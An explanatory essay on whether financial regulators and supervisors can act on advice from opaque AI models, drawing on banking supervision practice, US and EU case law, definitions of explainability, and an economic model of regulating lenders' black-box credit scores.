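# Whether and how regulators can rely on AI advice they cannot fully explain

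## What it means for a regulator to rely on unexplained advice

Regulators are public authorities that write the rules for an industry and make sure firms follow them. Supervisors are the officials who watch over particular firms, such as banks. Both work from advice their staff send them, including forecasts, inspection reports and ratings that rank firms by risk. A growing share of this material now comes from machine learning, a family of techniques in which a computer finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These models often predict well, but their users often can't fully trace how they get from the data to the answer, because the model is too complex or its owner keeps too much of it secret. Such a model is called opaque, or a black box.

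Whether an official may act on the output of an opaque model depends on whose model it is, what happens to a firm as a result, and what kind of explanation people can get for the output. Much of the evidence comes from banking, because bank supervisors had to decide whether to trust complex risk models long before the current wave of AI.

### Whose model it is

In the simplest case, the authority runs its own model. No supervisor has the staff to examine everything that every bank does, so most try to send their inspectors where the risk is highest. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision* (Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank paper, describes models that help by grouping firms by risk or detecting anomalies. Australia's securities regulator, for instance, has a system that flags unusual trading in real time, and its staff may then open an investigation. Brazil's central bank has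 a tool called ADAM that identifies borrowers on whom a lender has understated its likely losses. Supervisors can use such findings to demand that a bank set more money aside, according to *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report by the Bank for International Settlements. An authority that runs its own model holds the data and the code. It can back-test the model, which means checking its predictions against past outcomes that were not used to build it, and it can change or withdraw the model.

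A supervisor has much less control when the model belongs to the firm. Banks must hold capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses. Under the international Basel standards, a bank may use an internal model to calculate how much it needs, if its supervisor approves. The bank gains if the figure is low. When the Basel Committee first allowed this, it warned that a black box "not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in the resulting ratings. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite this warning in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the BIS that works with supervisors. They also note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk. The supervisor sees what the bank chooses or has to document, and the bank itself may not know much about the model. In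 a 2024 British survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

An official may also consult a large language model, a system that learns to predict the next word from vast amounts of text and can summarise a file, answer questions about it or draft a rule. Dohotaru and colleagues expect supervisors to use general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to condense long documents. The BIS is experimenting with a narrower tool, Project Raven, which reads banks' reports on their cyber defences and answers queries such as whether a bank has a policy on notifying data breaches. A general-purpose model has no record of past forecasts on the task in hand. It can give different answers to the same question, because it picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and it can state falsehoods with confidence. However, officials can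 check its summaries sooner than a model's forecasts of distress, because they can compare a summary with the document the same day but must wait a year to check a one-year forecast.

### When advice becomes the decision

Formally, the model recommends, and an official decides and answers for the result. Dohotaru and colleagues expect humans to keep deciding all critical matters even in the long term. Some law depends on this separation between advice and decision. The EU's data protection regulation gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, so whether the right applies depends partly on whether an official really made the decision.

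Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, think the separation will not last. In their account, an authority starts by using AI for simple, repetitive tasks, and staff review the output. The advice is repeatedly right, so reviewers come to accept it. It is also cheaper than staff, so managers extend it to harder tasks. Eventually the authority has no other source of analysis, and an official who wants to reject the advice has nothing to replace it with. Danielsson (2024), in *When AI becomes a central banker and supervisor*, calls such a system a "shadow decision-maker". Danielsson and Uthemann add that this trust rests on the wrong evidence, because it comes from everyday supervision, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little damage. The most serious advice concerns financial crises, which occur in a typical OECD country in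 one year out of 43 and differ each time.

Danielsson and Uthemann support this prediction with reasoning rather than cases. They report, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that most authorities were still using AI for routine forecasting, basic text analysis and low-level data processing. But even a crude score is enough for the mechanism to work, as long as nobody is in a position to contest it.

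An official who receives unexplained AI advice could contest it, given time, a second source of information and superiors who tolerate disagreement. The firm affected could contest it if it knew the grounds, and a judge could if the authority gave reasons that a court can review. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that a regulator's AI will always be able to explain itself in terms that any of these people can follow. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) draws on earlier work to argue that accountability requires someone who supplies information about the system, a forum that judges it, and consequences that follow from the judgement. If the developer fills all of these roles, no outsider can force a change.

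The same score can therefore be advice in one use and a decision in another. Suppose an authority inspects a bank because a model's score put it on a list. If the inspectors read the loan files and reach their own view, the score only determined which bank they inspected. If the authority instead raises the bank's capital requirement because of the score, and no one involved can say what would count against the score, then the score determined the outcome, regardless of who signed the letter.

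### Explainability and interpretability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a human can get an explanation of why a model produced its output. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that output. On these definitions, an interpretable model is always explainable, but an explainable model is not always interpretable, since people may be able to give reasons for an output without understanding the model's workings. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable should expect the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

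The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words the other way round. In its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, explainability concerns a system's mechanisms (the "how"), and interpretability concerns what its output means for the system's purpose (the "why"). The distinction draws on psychology. NIST (2021) reviewed experiments on how people make sense of numbers and reserved "interpretation" for relating an output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. NIST has since announced a revision of the framework, so its wording may change. Other writers treat the words as synonyms. A bank's promise to give its supervisor an "interpretable" model can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which definition each of them uses.

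### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Some models are interpretable by construction. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions: if a bank's capital is below 5% of its assets, and more than a third of its funding could leave within a month, flag it. Anyone can trace a given bank through the branches. An additive model gives each input a curve of its own and adds up the results:

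score = f₁(capital) + f₂(funding) + f₃(loan growth)

An analyst can plot each curve and read off what each input contributed to a particular bank's score. But because the formula is so simple, thin capital adds the same amount to the score whether or not the funding is stable, unless the builder includes a term for the combination.

Decision trees become harder to understand as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a suggestion that people can take in only about seven rules at a time, and many trees used in practice have more. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, each trained on a different part of the data, so a reader could follow any one tree without understanding the whole forest. A deep neural network has no part that a reader could follow in this way, because its thousands or billions of parameters interact across layers.

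For models like these, analysts turn to post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain an output after the model has produced it. SHAP, a common piece of software, divides a prediction among the inputs according to what each adds on average, known as its Shapley value. LIME makes slight changes to the inputs, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the output, for instance, that a bank would not have been flagged if it had one more percentage point of capital. Explanations of a single output, like that one, are local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for instance, that it puts most weight on funding across all banks. An official who has only a global explanation does not know why the model flagged a particular bank, and even many local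 explanations may not show how the model behaves in general.

The explaining method is separate from the model, so it can give a plausible but wrong account of how the model produced an output. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. It was one of the four principles in a 2020 NIST draft on explainable AI, which Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) summarised. The problem is easy to overlook with language models because they give reasons for their answers in fluent prose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that these reasons may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

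### Who needs which explanation

*Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations by who has to use them, drawing on more than a hundred projects with public bodies and similar organisations. Developers use explanations to find mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts which police officers are at risk of misconduct. If its training records include the later verdict on each incident, the model will look accurate in tests because it relies on information that won't be available when it is used. A list of its most influential inputs can reveal the error. Senior officials who decide whether to adopt a model need an explanation of its general behaviour (a global explanation), in the terms of their own field, to judge whether that behaviour is reasonable.

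The supervisor in charge of a particular bank needs a local explanation, one that gives the reasons for the warning about that bank. The supervisor uses it to judge whether the warning is sound and to choose what to do, since a bank short of stable funding calls for different inspectors from a bank with bad property loans. Amarasinghe and colleagues warn, however, that the factors a model weighs heavily are not necessarily causes. The affected firm needs reasons specific enough to dispute, especially where the data are wrong, and some idea of what it could change.

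A court has a narrower interest. It must be able to tell whether the reasons before it are the ones on which the authority acted. American credit law makes a similar demand of lenders. As O'Shaughnessy describes it, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and may not leave out a principal one. The lender does not have to show how each factor affected the result. The rule therefore requires a faithful explanation of the individual decision, but not of the model's inner workings. It protects borrowers, and different law governs a bank's dispute with its supervisor, but the example shows that a legal duty to give reasons need not be a duty to use an interpretable model.

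### An invented example: 1,000 banks

In a hypothetical example, a supervisor oversees 1,000 banks, of which 20 will get into distress within a year, and has enough inspectors to visit 60. An opaque model produces one list of 60 banks. A simple leverage rule produces another by taking the 60 banks with the least capital relative to their total assets. A year later, the supervisor compares both lists with the banks that got into distress.

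| | Opaque model | Leverage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banks flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Distressed banks flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Distressed banks missed | 4 | 8 |
| Sound banks flagged | 44 | 48 |
| Hit rate (share of distressed banks flagged) | 16/20 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 16/60 ≈ 27% | 12/60 = 20% |

The model is better on both measures, but nearly three out of four of its warnings are still false, which is normal when the event is rare. Sixty banks chosen at random would include 1.2 distressed banks on average. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same point with inspections for lead in homes. If 5% of households have a lead hazard, a model that is right about only 30% of the homes it flags is still a large improvement on random visits. They also advise against judging such models by overall accuracy. Here, a supervisor who flagged no banks would classify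 98% of them correctly, compared with 95.2% (952 of 1,000) for the opaque model.

The totals don't show how many distressed banks appear on both lists. There are 20 distressed banks in all, so at least 8 must appear on both. The rule may therefore catch anywhere from zero to 4 banks that the model misses, and a supervisor thinking of dropping the rule would want to know how many.

The regulator must still decide how far to trust each name on the model's list. Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is acting on false warnings, and under-reliance is dismissing true ones. If staff illness cuts the 60 visits to 40, the official must strike 20 names from the list, which contains 16 distressed banks and 44 false alarms. Striking names at random leaves 10.7 distressed banks on average (16 × 40/60). If explanations allow the official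 to recognise 20 of the false alarms, all 16 distressed banks stay on the list and precision rises to 40%. If the explanations are persuasive but unfaithful to the model's reasoning, the official may strike the wrong names with some confidence and do worse than chance.

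## Why officials want reasons, and the case for acting without them

An official who strikes names off a model's list, or uses the list to raise a bank's capital requirement, may have to defend that choice to a superior, the bank or a judge, which is one reason to distrust advice that comes without an explanation. Officials also worry about unnoticed mistakes, models that favour their builders' interests, and conditions not covered by a model's training data. People who would act on the advice anyway mostly appeal to its track record. They point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose workings they don't understand, and that nobody fully understands human judgement either.

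### The duty to give reasons

A public authority must give reasons for its decisions, but under the leading American cases those reasons don't include the inner workings of a model it relies on. The legal objection to relying on an opaque model is that the authority can't say why the model produced its output, and so can't give its reasons. That objection works only if the law counts the model's inner workings among those reasons.

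The main American test comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The road safety agency, NHTSA, expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year and assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly a type that drivers could easily detach and leave detached. NHTSA could no longer predict that the rule would make more people wear a belt, so it withdrew the rule.

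The U.S. Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not adequately explained its decision. An agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Court said NHTSA had ignored a critical difference between the two kinds of belt, because a manual belt protects only people who fasten it, while an automatic belt stays in use until someone detaches it. The agency also hadn't explained why it didn't require belts that can't be detached. The judges refused to supply reasons the agency had left out, but said they would uphold a decision of "less than ideal clarity" if they could follow the agency's reasoning. The fault lay in what NHTSA concluded from its forecast, so a fully transparent forecasting model would not have fixed it, and the Court's test does not rule out an opaque one.

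Eighteen days earlier, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court had let an agency rely on a prediction that nobody could check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, though its own staff conceded that they could not rigorously verify the risk over such long periods. A lower court wanted the uncertainty to be able to affect each licence. The Supreme Court sided with the Commission because the Commission had disclosed what might go wrong, such as water reaching the waste after a geological fault or a meteor strike, and had used the assumption only for a limited purpose. The Commission had also offset any optimism with cautious figures elsewhere, such as assuming that all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before workers sealed the site. The judges added that courts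 should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

A supervisor using an opaque model could do much the same by stating how uncertain a score is and leaving a margin for error. The ruling settled that the decision was the Commission's to make, but it doesn't show that the Commission's prediction was right, and the waste may still leak.

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, build on these cases to argue that American agencies can lawfully rely on models they can't fully explain. On their account, an agency would have to disclose what the model predicts and what it is trained to optimise. The agency would also have to justify the trade-offs in those choices, answer serious public comments on them, and show by testing that the model does what the agency claims. They compare the model to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises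 someone for storing food at the wrong temperature must show that the thermometer is accurate and was used properly.

Coglianese and Lehr's closest precedent is *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), in which a federal court upheld the listing of Cook Inlet's beluga whales as endangered. The fisheries agency relied on a statistical model that put the risk of extinction at 26% within 100 years and 70% within 300. The state of Alaska complained that the agency had not explained why it chose this model from 31 candidates. The court disagreed. The agency had run more than ten thousand trials, chosen the version that best fitted the observed decline and sent it to independent reviewers, and Alaska had no better method to offer. Coglianese and Lehr stress that the court never asked how the model worked internally or why it performed well.

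The precedent is weaker than Coglianese and Lehr suggest. The whale model used traditional statistics, in which people specify how the inputs relate to the result. Reviewers, some of them from Alaska's own wildlife department, could examine those assumptions, and the court didn't need to examine the model itself because they had done so. Reviewers of a black box can examine the test results and the design choices, but not the rule that the model learned. Coglianese and Lehr concede that deference to expert officials may suit automated systems less well when the output alone determines what the agency does, although they see no fundamental obstacle.

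American courts may also have become less patient with complexity. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Caputo (2026) reads the Court's retrenchment since then as an effort to shrink government back to a size generalists can understand. *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of laws, not the quality of forecasts, but judges who share the aim Caputo describes might ask more about a black box than the judge in the whale case did.

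### When a score counts as the decision

The EU Court of Justice has ruled on when a calculation counts as a decision rather than advice. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, a lender had refused someone credit because of a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It was unclear whether the EU's rules on automated decisions applied to SCHUFA, because it only produced the score and the lender refused the credit. The court held that the rules did apply, because calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

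The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court also read the rule as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The rule has exceptions, and according to Michalsons, another law firm, the Court sent the case back to Germany for a court there to decide whether a national exemption permits such scoring. The ruling protects individuals, not companies, so a bank could not rely on it against its supervisor. Still, any authority can use the ruling's test of how strongly its officials draw on the score.

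Once the rules on automated decisions apply, people also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers have long argued over how much information this requires. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) describe one camp that found a workable right to an explanation in the regulation and another that thought the right too vague to enforce. They warned that the right might give only an illusion of remedy, because the regulation doesn't say what kind of explanation would be enough.

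The Dutch Council of State (Raad van State, 2017) considered a system that left officials much less to decide. Anyone planning a project, such as a livestock farm, that would deposit nitrogen on protected nature areas had to enter it into AERIUS, a government calculator. If the result stayed within 1 mole of nitrogen (14 grams) per hectare per year, the project could generally go ahead without a permit. Once these projects had used 95% of the nitrogen set aside for them, the limit fell automatically to 0.05 moles. For larger projects, the authority granted a permit based on the calculation, as long as total nitrogen stayed within an amount the government had assessed in advance. Nobody assessed each project's nitrogen separately. The Council did not object in principle to such permits, but it asked the EU Court of Justice whether European nature law allowed them.

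One of the Council's rulings that day also set requirements for the use of AERIUS itself. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complains that legal journals had overlooked this part, which concerns whether people can find out the choices, data and assumptions behind the software. AERIUS is not a machine-learning model, and in principle experts can follow every step of its calculation. But an applicant who distrusts the result usually needs to know what went into the calculation more than how it works. RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, checked AERIUS and found that it worked correctly and that its results did not differ inexplicably from those of the institute's own systems. It also found that the government had given no justification for several policy decisions to use higher emission figures in AERIUS than elsewhere, which a court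 can review without following the calculation.

### Contesting the result

A firm that wants to contest a decision has to know what to dispute. It can't learn this from an opaque model, so the right to contest seems useless. Parents whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of fraud in the childcare benefits scandal had much the same difficulty.

Coglianese and Lehr think an authority can meet this objection by disclosing the data it holds on the person affected, the model's error rate on test cases, and evidence that it applied the announced model correctly. Cryptographic methods can supply that evidence without revealing the model. Suppose a supervisor uses the opaque model from the earlier example to raise a bank's capital requirement. With these disclosures, the bank could discover that the supervisor has the wrong figure for its funding, point out that 44 of the model's 60 warnings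 were false, and confirm that the supervisor had not run an outdated version.

But the bank may instead argue that, although the data are right and the model is good on average, its loans grew fast only because it took over a sound competitor. To make this argument, the bank has to know that loan growth affected its score, which none of the three disclosures would reveal. Averill (2024), in *Algorithmic Reason-Giving, Arbitrary and Capricious Review*, compares algorithms to policies, which have always forced agencies to trade off individual consideration against central management. The comparison is apt, but an official with an unexplained score can't tell which facts would justify an exception, as an official applying a written policy usually can.

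American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant. According to O'Shaughnessy, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declared in 2022 that lenders can't excuse themselves by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The Bureau also warned that reasons taken from an approximate copy of the model might not be accurate enough. The Bureau had been more accommodating under the previous administration, so lenders could not count on either position to last.

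How much a firm needs to know about its score therefore depends on what the authority does with it. A bank that receives an extra inspection can open its books and show the inspectors that nothing is wrong, but a bank that must raise capital because of its score needs to know at least the main factors behind it.

### Who answers for a mistake

The moral version of the objection starts from the idea that people are responsible only for mistakes they could have avoided. An official who can't see why a model is wrong can't avoid its mistakes. The model can't be responsible for anything, so it seems that nobody is responsible for them.

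However, Coglianese and Lehr point out that people design even a fully automatic system, decide to adopt it and can stop using it. Officials can be responsible for what they have the model predict, how many false alarms they allow and how thoroughly they test it, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular error. We hold a hospital responsible for buying an untested scanner without expecting its managers to explain how each image went wrong.

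This answer holds only if someone made those choices knowingly, and a table of numbers can hide the fact that they were choices. Victor Gilinsky, one of the nuclear commissioners in the *Baltimore Gas* case, accepted the no-leak assumption for individual licences. But he thought the Commission should directly confront whether to license any reactors while the waste problem remained unsolved, instead of hiding the answer in a table. A risk score can hide a choice in the same way. If the software flags 60 banks by default, that setting may determine how many troubled banks the authority is prepared to miss without any official having consciously decided it.

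### Catching errors before acting

Explanations would be most useful to officials if they exposed mistakes in time to correct them. Expecting them to do so assumes that officials have information the model lacks, and that seeing the model's reasons lets them use it. The first assumption is plausible. In *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018) use the term "unknown knowns" for facts that are outside a model's scope but known to the official.

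Suppose a model flags a bank that gets most of its funding from one depositor. The supervisor knows that the depositor is the bank's parent company, which has signed a contract not to withdraw the money. If the model flagged the bank because of its funding, the supervisor can discount the warning, but if it flagged the bank because of bad property loans, the contract is irrelevant. The supervisor can't tell which it is from a score of 0.83 alone.

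But the supervisor can find out without understanding the whole model. If the authority runs the model itself, an analyst can change the funding figure, run it again and see whether the warning disappears. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it works however complex the model is, although an unrealistic combination of inputs may give a meaningless result. So this ground for distrust is a stronger reason to demand access to the model and time to experiment with it than to demand a readable formula. It also gives officials a reason to be careful with ready-made explanations. O'Shaughnessy cites research in which data scientists had no reliable way to choose between explanation methods that disagreed.

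### Models that serve someone else's interest

Regulators have more trouble getting access to a model when somebody else owns it. A supervisor who can't follow a bank's internal model may not be able to tell whether an error in it is an honest mistake or was made to suit the bank, so it seems the supervisor should insist on an explanation.

An explanation would catch a crude manipulation, such as a model that ignores a whole class of risky loans, but not a careful one. For example, a bank could build ten versions of a model that fit its past losses equally well but estimate the capital it needs at anywhere from €8 billion to €12 billion, then submit the one with the €8 billion estimate. The supervisor could understand that version perfectly and find nothing wrong with it, because the bias lies in the bank's choice of version. Alaska made this kind of complaint about the whale model, and the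 agency answered with a record of how it had compared the alternatives. A supervisor would need the same kind of record from the bank. Comparing forecasts with actual losses also helps, but in good years a model that understates risk looks accurate too.

Authorities that buy their tools from outside suppliers face a milder form of the problem, since the supplier may keep the model secret to protect its business. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, a law journal article, concludes that publishing the secret code is usually unnecessary. It recommends that governments record what they wanted the algorithm to do and how they tested it, and that suppliers tell the agency how they developed it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* goes further and argues that suppliers themselves should have transparency duties, partly because the industry has so much influence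 over how far such duties extend. Both proposals require agency staff who can use the information they receive.

### Conditions that the model has not seen

A model's test results show how well it did on past data. If conditions change, someone who knows why the model works can consider whether those reasons still hold, rather than having to wait for it to fail, as they would if they knew only how often it had been right.

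Amarasinghe and colleagues note that the circumstances around policy problems keep changing, and that a standard way of testing models can hide the effect on their accuracy. Analysts often split their records at random into a part for training and a part for testing. A model may then train on records from 2020 and be tested on events from 2018, whereas officials have to predict future events from past records. The model can therefore be much more accurate in the test than in use.

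Testing only on later years removes that mistake, and software can warn when a bank's figures look unlike anything in the training data. Neither helps when the figures look normal but no longer mean the same thing. For example, a model might have learned that banks with many small depositors are safe, because those depositors used to withdraw their money slowly. Once they all have banking apps, they can withdraw it overnight. The share of small deposits hasn't changed, so the software gives no warning. A supervisor who knew that the model relied on depositors being slow to withdraw might spot the problem in advance.

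An explanation would be enough only if the supervisor also knew about the apps and saw the connection. Test results can't replace this kind of knowledge, as they largely can for a faulty thermometer. This ground for distrust is the hardest to address with better records or more access.

### Medicines, experts and the argument from reliability

The case for acting without reasons is that an official may act on advice from a process that is usually right in cases of the same kind. Tests against known outcomes can show that a process is usually right, even if nobody knows why. So an official may act on the advice of an opaque model that has passed such tests.

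Medicine is the standard example. Preece and colleagues observe that doctors often don't know how a treatment works at the molecular level, particularly with certain drugs, but have solid evidence that it does work. They suggest collecting similar evidence about AI in the public sector, so that trusted bodies could recommend particular tools. If we refused every drug with an unknown mechanism, patients would suffer needlessly. A supervisor who ignores an accurate warning because it lacks an explanation may do comparable harm to a bank's depositors.

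People also rely on human experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Patients rarely follow a surgeon's reasoning, but they ask how earlier operations went, what other doctors think and whether the surgeon profits from operating. An authority can ask similar questions about a model. Experts don't fully understand their own reasoning either. An experienced bank examiner may sense that something is wrong long before being able to say what. Coglianese and Lehr note that courts have never demanded a psychological explanation of why officials reached a decision. They argue that if judges don't need to look inside an official's mind, judges needn't worry much about looking inside an algorithm.

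Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, add that human administrators are prone to well-documented errors and biases, both individually and in groups, sometimes with tragic results. An opaque model should therefore be compared with an ordinary official who has limited time, not with an ideal reasoner. Opaque advice was a problem for democracies long before machine learning. Caputo argues that since 1887 American government has had to become more sophisticated to keep up with technology, and that this has made agencies opaque to the courts and to Congress.

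The comparison with experts has limits. A judge can't read an official's mind but can hold the official to the reasons given, and lawyers can ask follow-up questions. Lawyers can question a language model too, but its answers may not accurately describe how it produced its advice. Officials also make different mistakes. One examiner may be too hard on small banks and another too soft, and an appeal may put the case before someone else. If a whole authority uses one model, the same mistake recurs in every similar case, and running the model again will only confirm it.

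A more serious flaw in the comparison with medicines is the number of cases. A drug trial can give a treatment to hundreds of patients and compare them with others, chosen at random, who don't receive it. Suppose a drug works in all 300 patients who take it. If its true success rate were only 99%, a perfect result would have about a 5% chance of occurring, so the true rate is probably at least that high.

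At the rate given earlier, one crisis per country every 43 years, data on 20 countries over 20 years (400 country-years) would contain about nine financial crises. Even if a model predicted all nine, its true hit rate could be as low as 72%, because a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of predicting them all. The true rate could be even lower, because several of the crises may be the same one spreading from country to country, and the next crisis may not resemble the last. The calculation also leaves out false alarms.

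A trial also measures whether patients recover, whereas a back-test measures only whether a prediction came true. Preece and colleagues insist on this difference between a system's outputs and its impact. If a supervisor acts on a warning and the bank survives, nobody knows whether the warning was false or the action worked. To run anything like a drug trial, the authority would have to choose at random which banks to inspect on the model's advice and which to leave to the usual procedure, then compare how they fare. This is feasible for routine inspections but not for financial crises.

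Preece and colleagues warn that a proven intervention may fail in a new setting because of unknown factors, and they want agencies to keep collecting results after adopting a tool. Supervisors can realistically do this for scores on individual banks. With 20 cases of distress a year, as in the invented example, a supervisor would have 200 after a decade, enough to learn how often the model misses distress and whether its performance is getting worse. The argument from reliability can justify using such a model to plan inspections, even if nobody can explain it. Advice about a crisis has no comparable record, which is why Danielsson and Uthemann's criteria for using AI include how much data there is and how serious a mistake would be. An official who receives such advice also has to judge its reasoning or find other evidence that supports it.

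## Theory: when accepting an opaque model is the better choice

A regulator that allows models it can't follow gains accuracy but loses some control over the firms that build them. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on what the regulator and the firm each want, and on how much of the model the regulator can see. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) analyse this tradeoff for a lender that scores loan applicants. They find that the regulator often does better to allow complex models and check each one against a short description of its behaviour.

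### A regulator, a lender and a model too complex to describe

Economists study delegation with principal–agent models, in which one party (the principal) leaves a task to another (the agent) whose aims differ from its own. Here the regulator is the principal and the lender is the agent. The lender builds a model that uses an applicant's credit record to predict their chance of repayment, and wants these predictions to be as accurate as possible on average. The regulator wants something slightly different. For instance, it may care mostly about accuracy in a recession, or want similar scores for different ethnic groups.

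The regulator can't inspect the whole model, either because the model has too many parameters to communicate or because the lender keeps it secret. The regulator gets only a description of how the model's scores vary with a few facts about the applicants. This description is a linear regression, the weighted sum of those facts that comes closest to the scores. Many models share the same description, so the regulator can't tell them apart.

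A regulator could allow only models that are a weighted sum of a few facts. The description of such a model is complete, so the regulator can in effect dictate every weight. Alternatively, the regulator could allow any model whose description has the weights it demands. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender then adopts those weights for the facts in the description and keeps its own preferred model in every other respect.

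Let R be the score that the regulator would like an applicant to get, and L the score that the lender would like. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator if

min E[(L − R − b·s)²] < min E[(R − c·t)²]

Here s is the facts in the description, t is the facts in the simple model, and E is the average over all applicants. The weights b and c are those that minimize each side. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that the description misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model can't reproduce. Full transparency is therefore better if the lender and the regulator disagree strongly about something the description leaves out, or if a simple model closely reproduces the regulator's ideal score.

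This example is loosely based on one in the paper, with invented numbers. Half of all applicants have defaulted before, and some in each half have a credit line secured on their home. The regulator, thinking of a recession, believes a credit line lowers the chance of repayment by 6 percentage points for people who have defaulted and by 2 for everyone else. The lender, thinking of an average year, believes it makes no difference for people who have defaulted and raises the chance by 4 points for everyone else. They therefore disagree by 6 points about every applicant with a credit line.

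If the description covers only past defaults, the lender can treat credit lines as it likes, and the regulator's loss is proportional to 6² = 36. If the regulator instead insists on a simple model that uses only past defaults, credit lines no longer affect the score. The regulator's loss is then proportional to the average of 6² and 2², which is 20, so the simple model is better. If the lender and the regulator disagreed by only 3 points, the loss from the complex model would be 9, and the regulator should allow it.

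Some differences between the regulator's aims and the lender's do no harm. The regulator may worry most about young borrowers and the lender about its typical customer, while both agree on how risky any given borrower is. A simple model has to compromise between the two groups, so the regulator and the lender would want different weights. A flexible model can be right about both groups, as long as both appear in its data. The same would apply to an authority that buys a warning model built mostly on data from foreign banks, if the same figures indicate the same risk in both countries.

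This part of the theory assumes that the flexible model has enough data to learn the true risk of every group. In *Will scarce data on rare events…*, a blog post about AI in finance, the UCL Department of Statistical Science (2023) notes that interpretable models can do better than AI when samples are small. A supervisor who sees 20 banks a year get into distress has to take this into account, though a lender with hundreds of thousands of customers can ignore it.

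### Aiming the description at the conflict

The regulator in the example chose the wrong fact to describe. Had it described credit lines instead of past defaults, it could have set their average weight itself, and its loss from the complex model would have fallen from 36 to zero.

Common explanation software such as SHAP might not make that choice. If past defaults affect the scores more than credit lines do, a summary of the model's average behaviour will describe the effect of past defaults, which lender and regulator already agree on. Blattner and colleagues prove that the best description instead uses the facts that best predict the disagreement, L − R. A regulator worried about unequal treatment of ethnic groups should ask about the facts that best predict ethnicity, even if they barely help predict repayment, and one worried about recessions should ask about the facts that identify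 people who repay in good times and default in bad ones.

To follow this advice, a regulator has to know which conflict to look for and what its own ideal score would be. The second is hard for an authority that can't build such a model itself. The theory also assumes that the lender wants accurate predictions, whereas a bank may skew its internal model so that it can hold less capital. Blattner and colleagues also consider fining lenders when their loans go bad, which requires no description of the model. But the fines would come late, and a regulator that sees only the results can't easily tell bad choices from bad luck.

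### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit records of people who opened a credit card in 2012. For the lender's model, they trained boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, on 518 variables and four-fifths of the records, and measured the results on the rest. The simple models and the descriptions used five variables each. The hypothetical lender approved everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%. The regulator wanted minority and majority applicants to get similar scores. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and the lender's model did not use it.

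| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general description | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted description | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

Both gaps are the majority's figure minus the minority's. The error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A lender that gave everybody the average score would have an error of about 0.13.

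The targeted description almost eliminated the approval gap, with little further loss of accuracy. Three of its five variables differed from those in the general description. The general description used records of late payment and debt collection, while the targeted one relied more on measures of access to credit, such as a person's average card limit.

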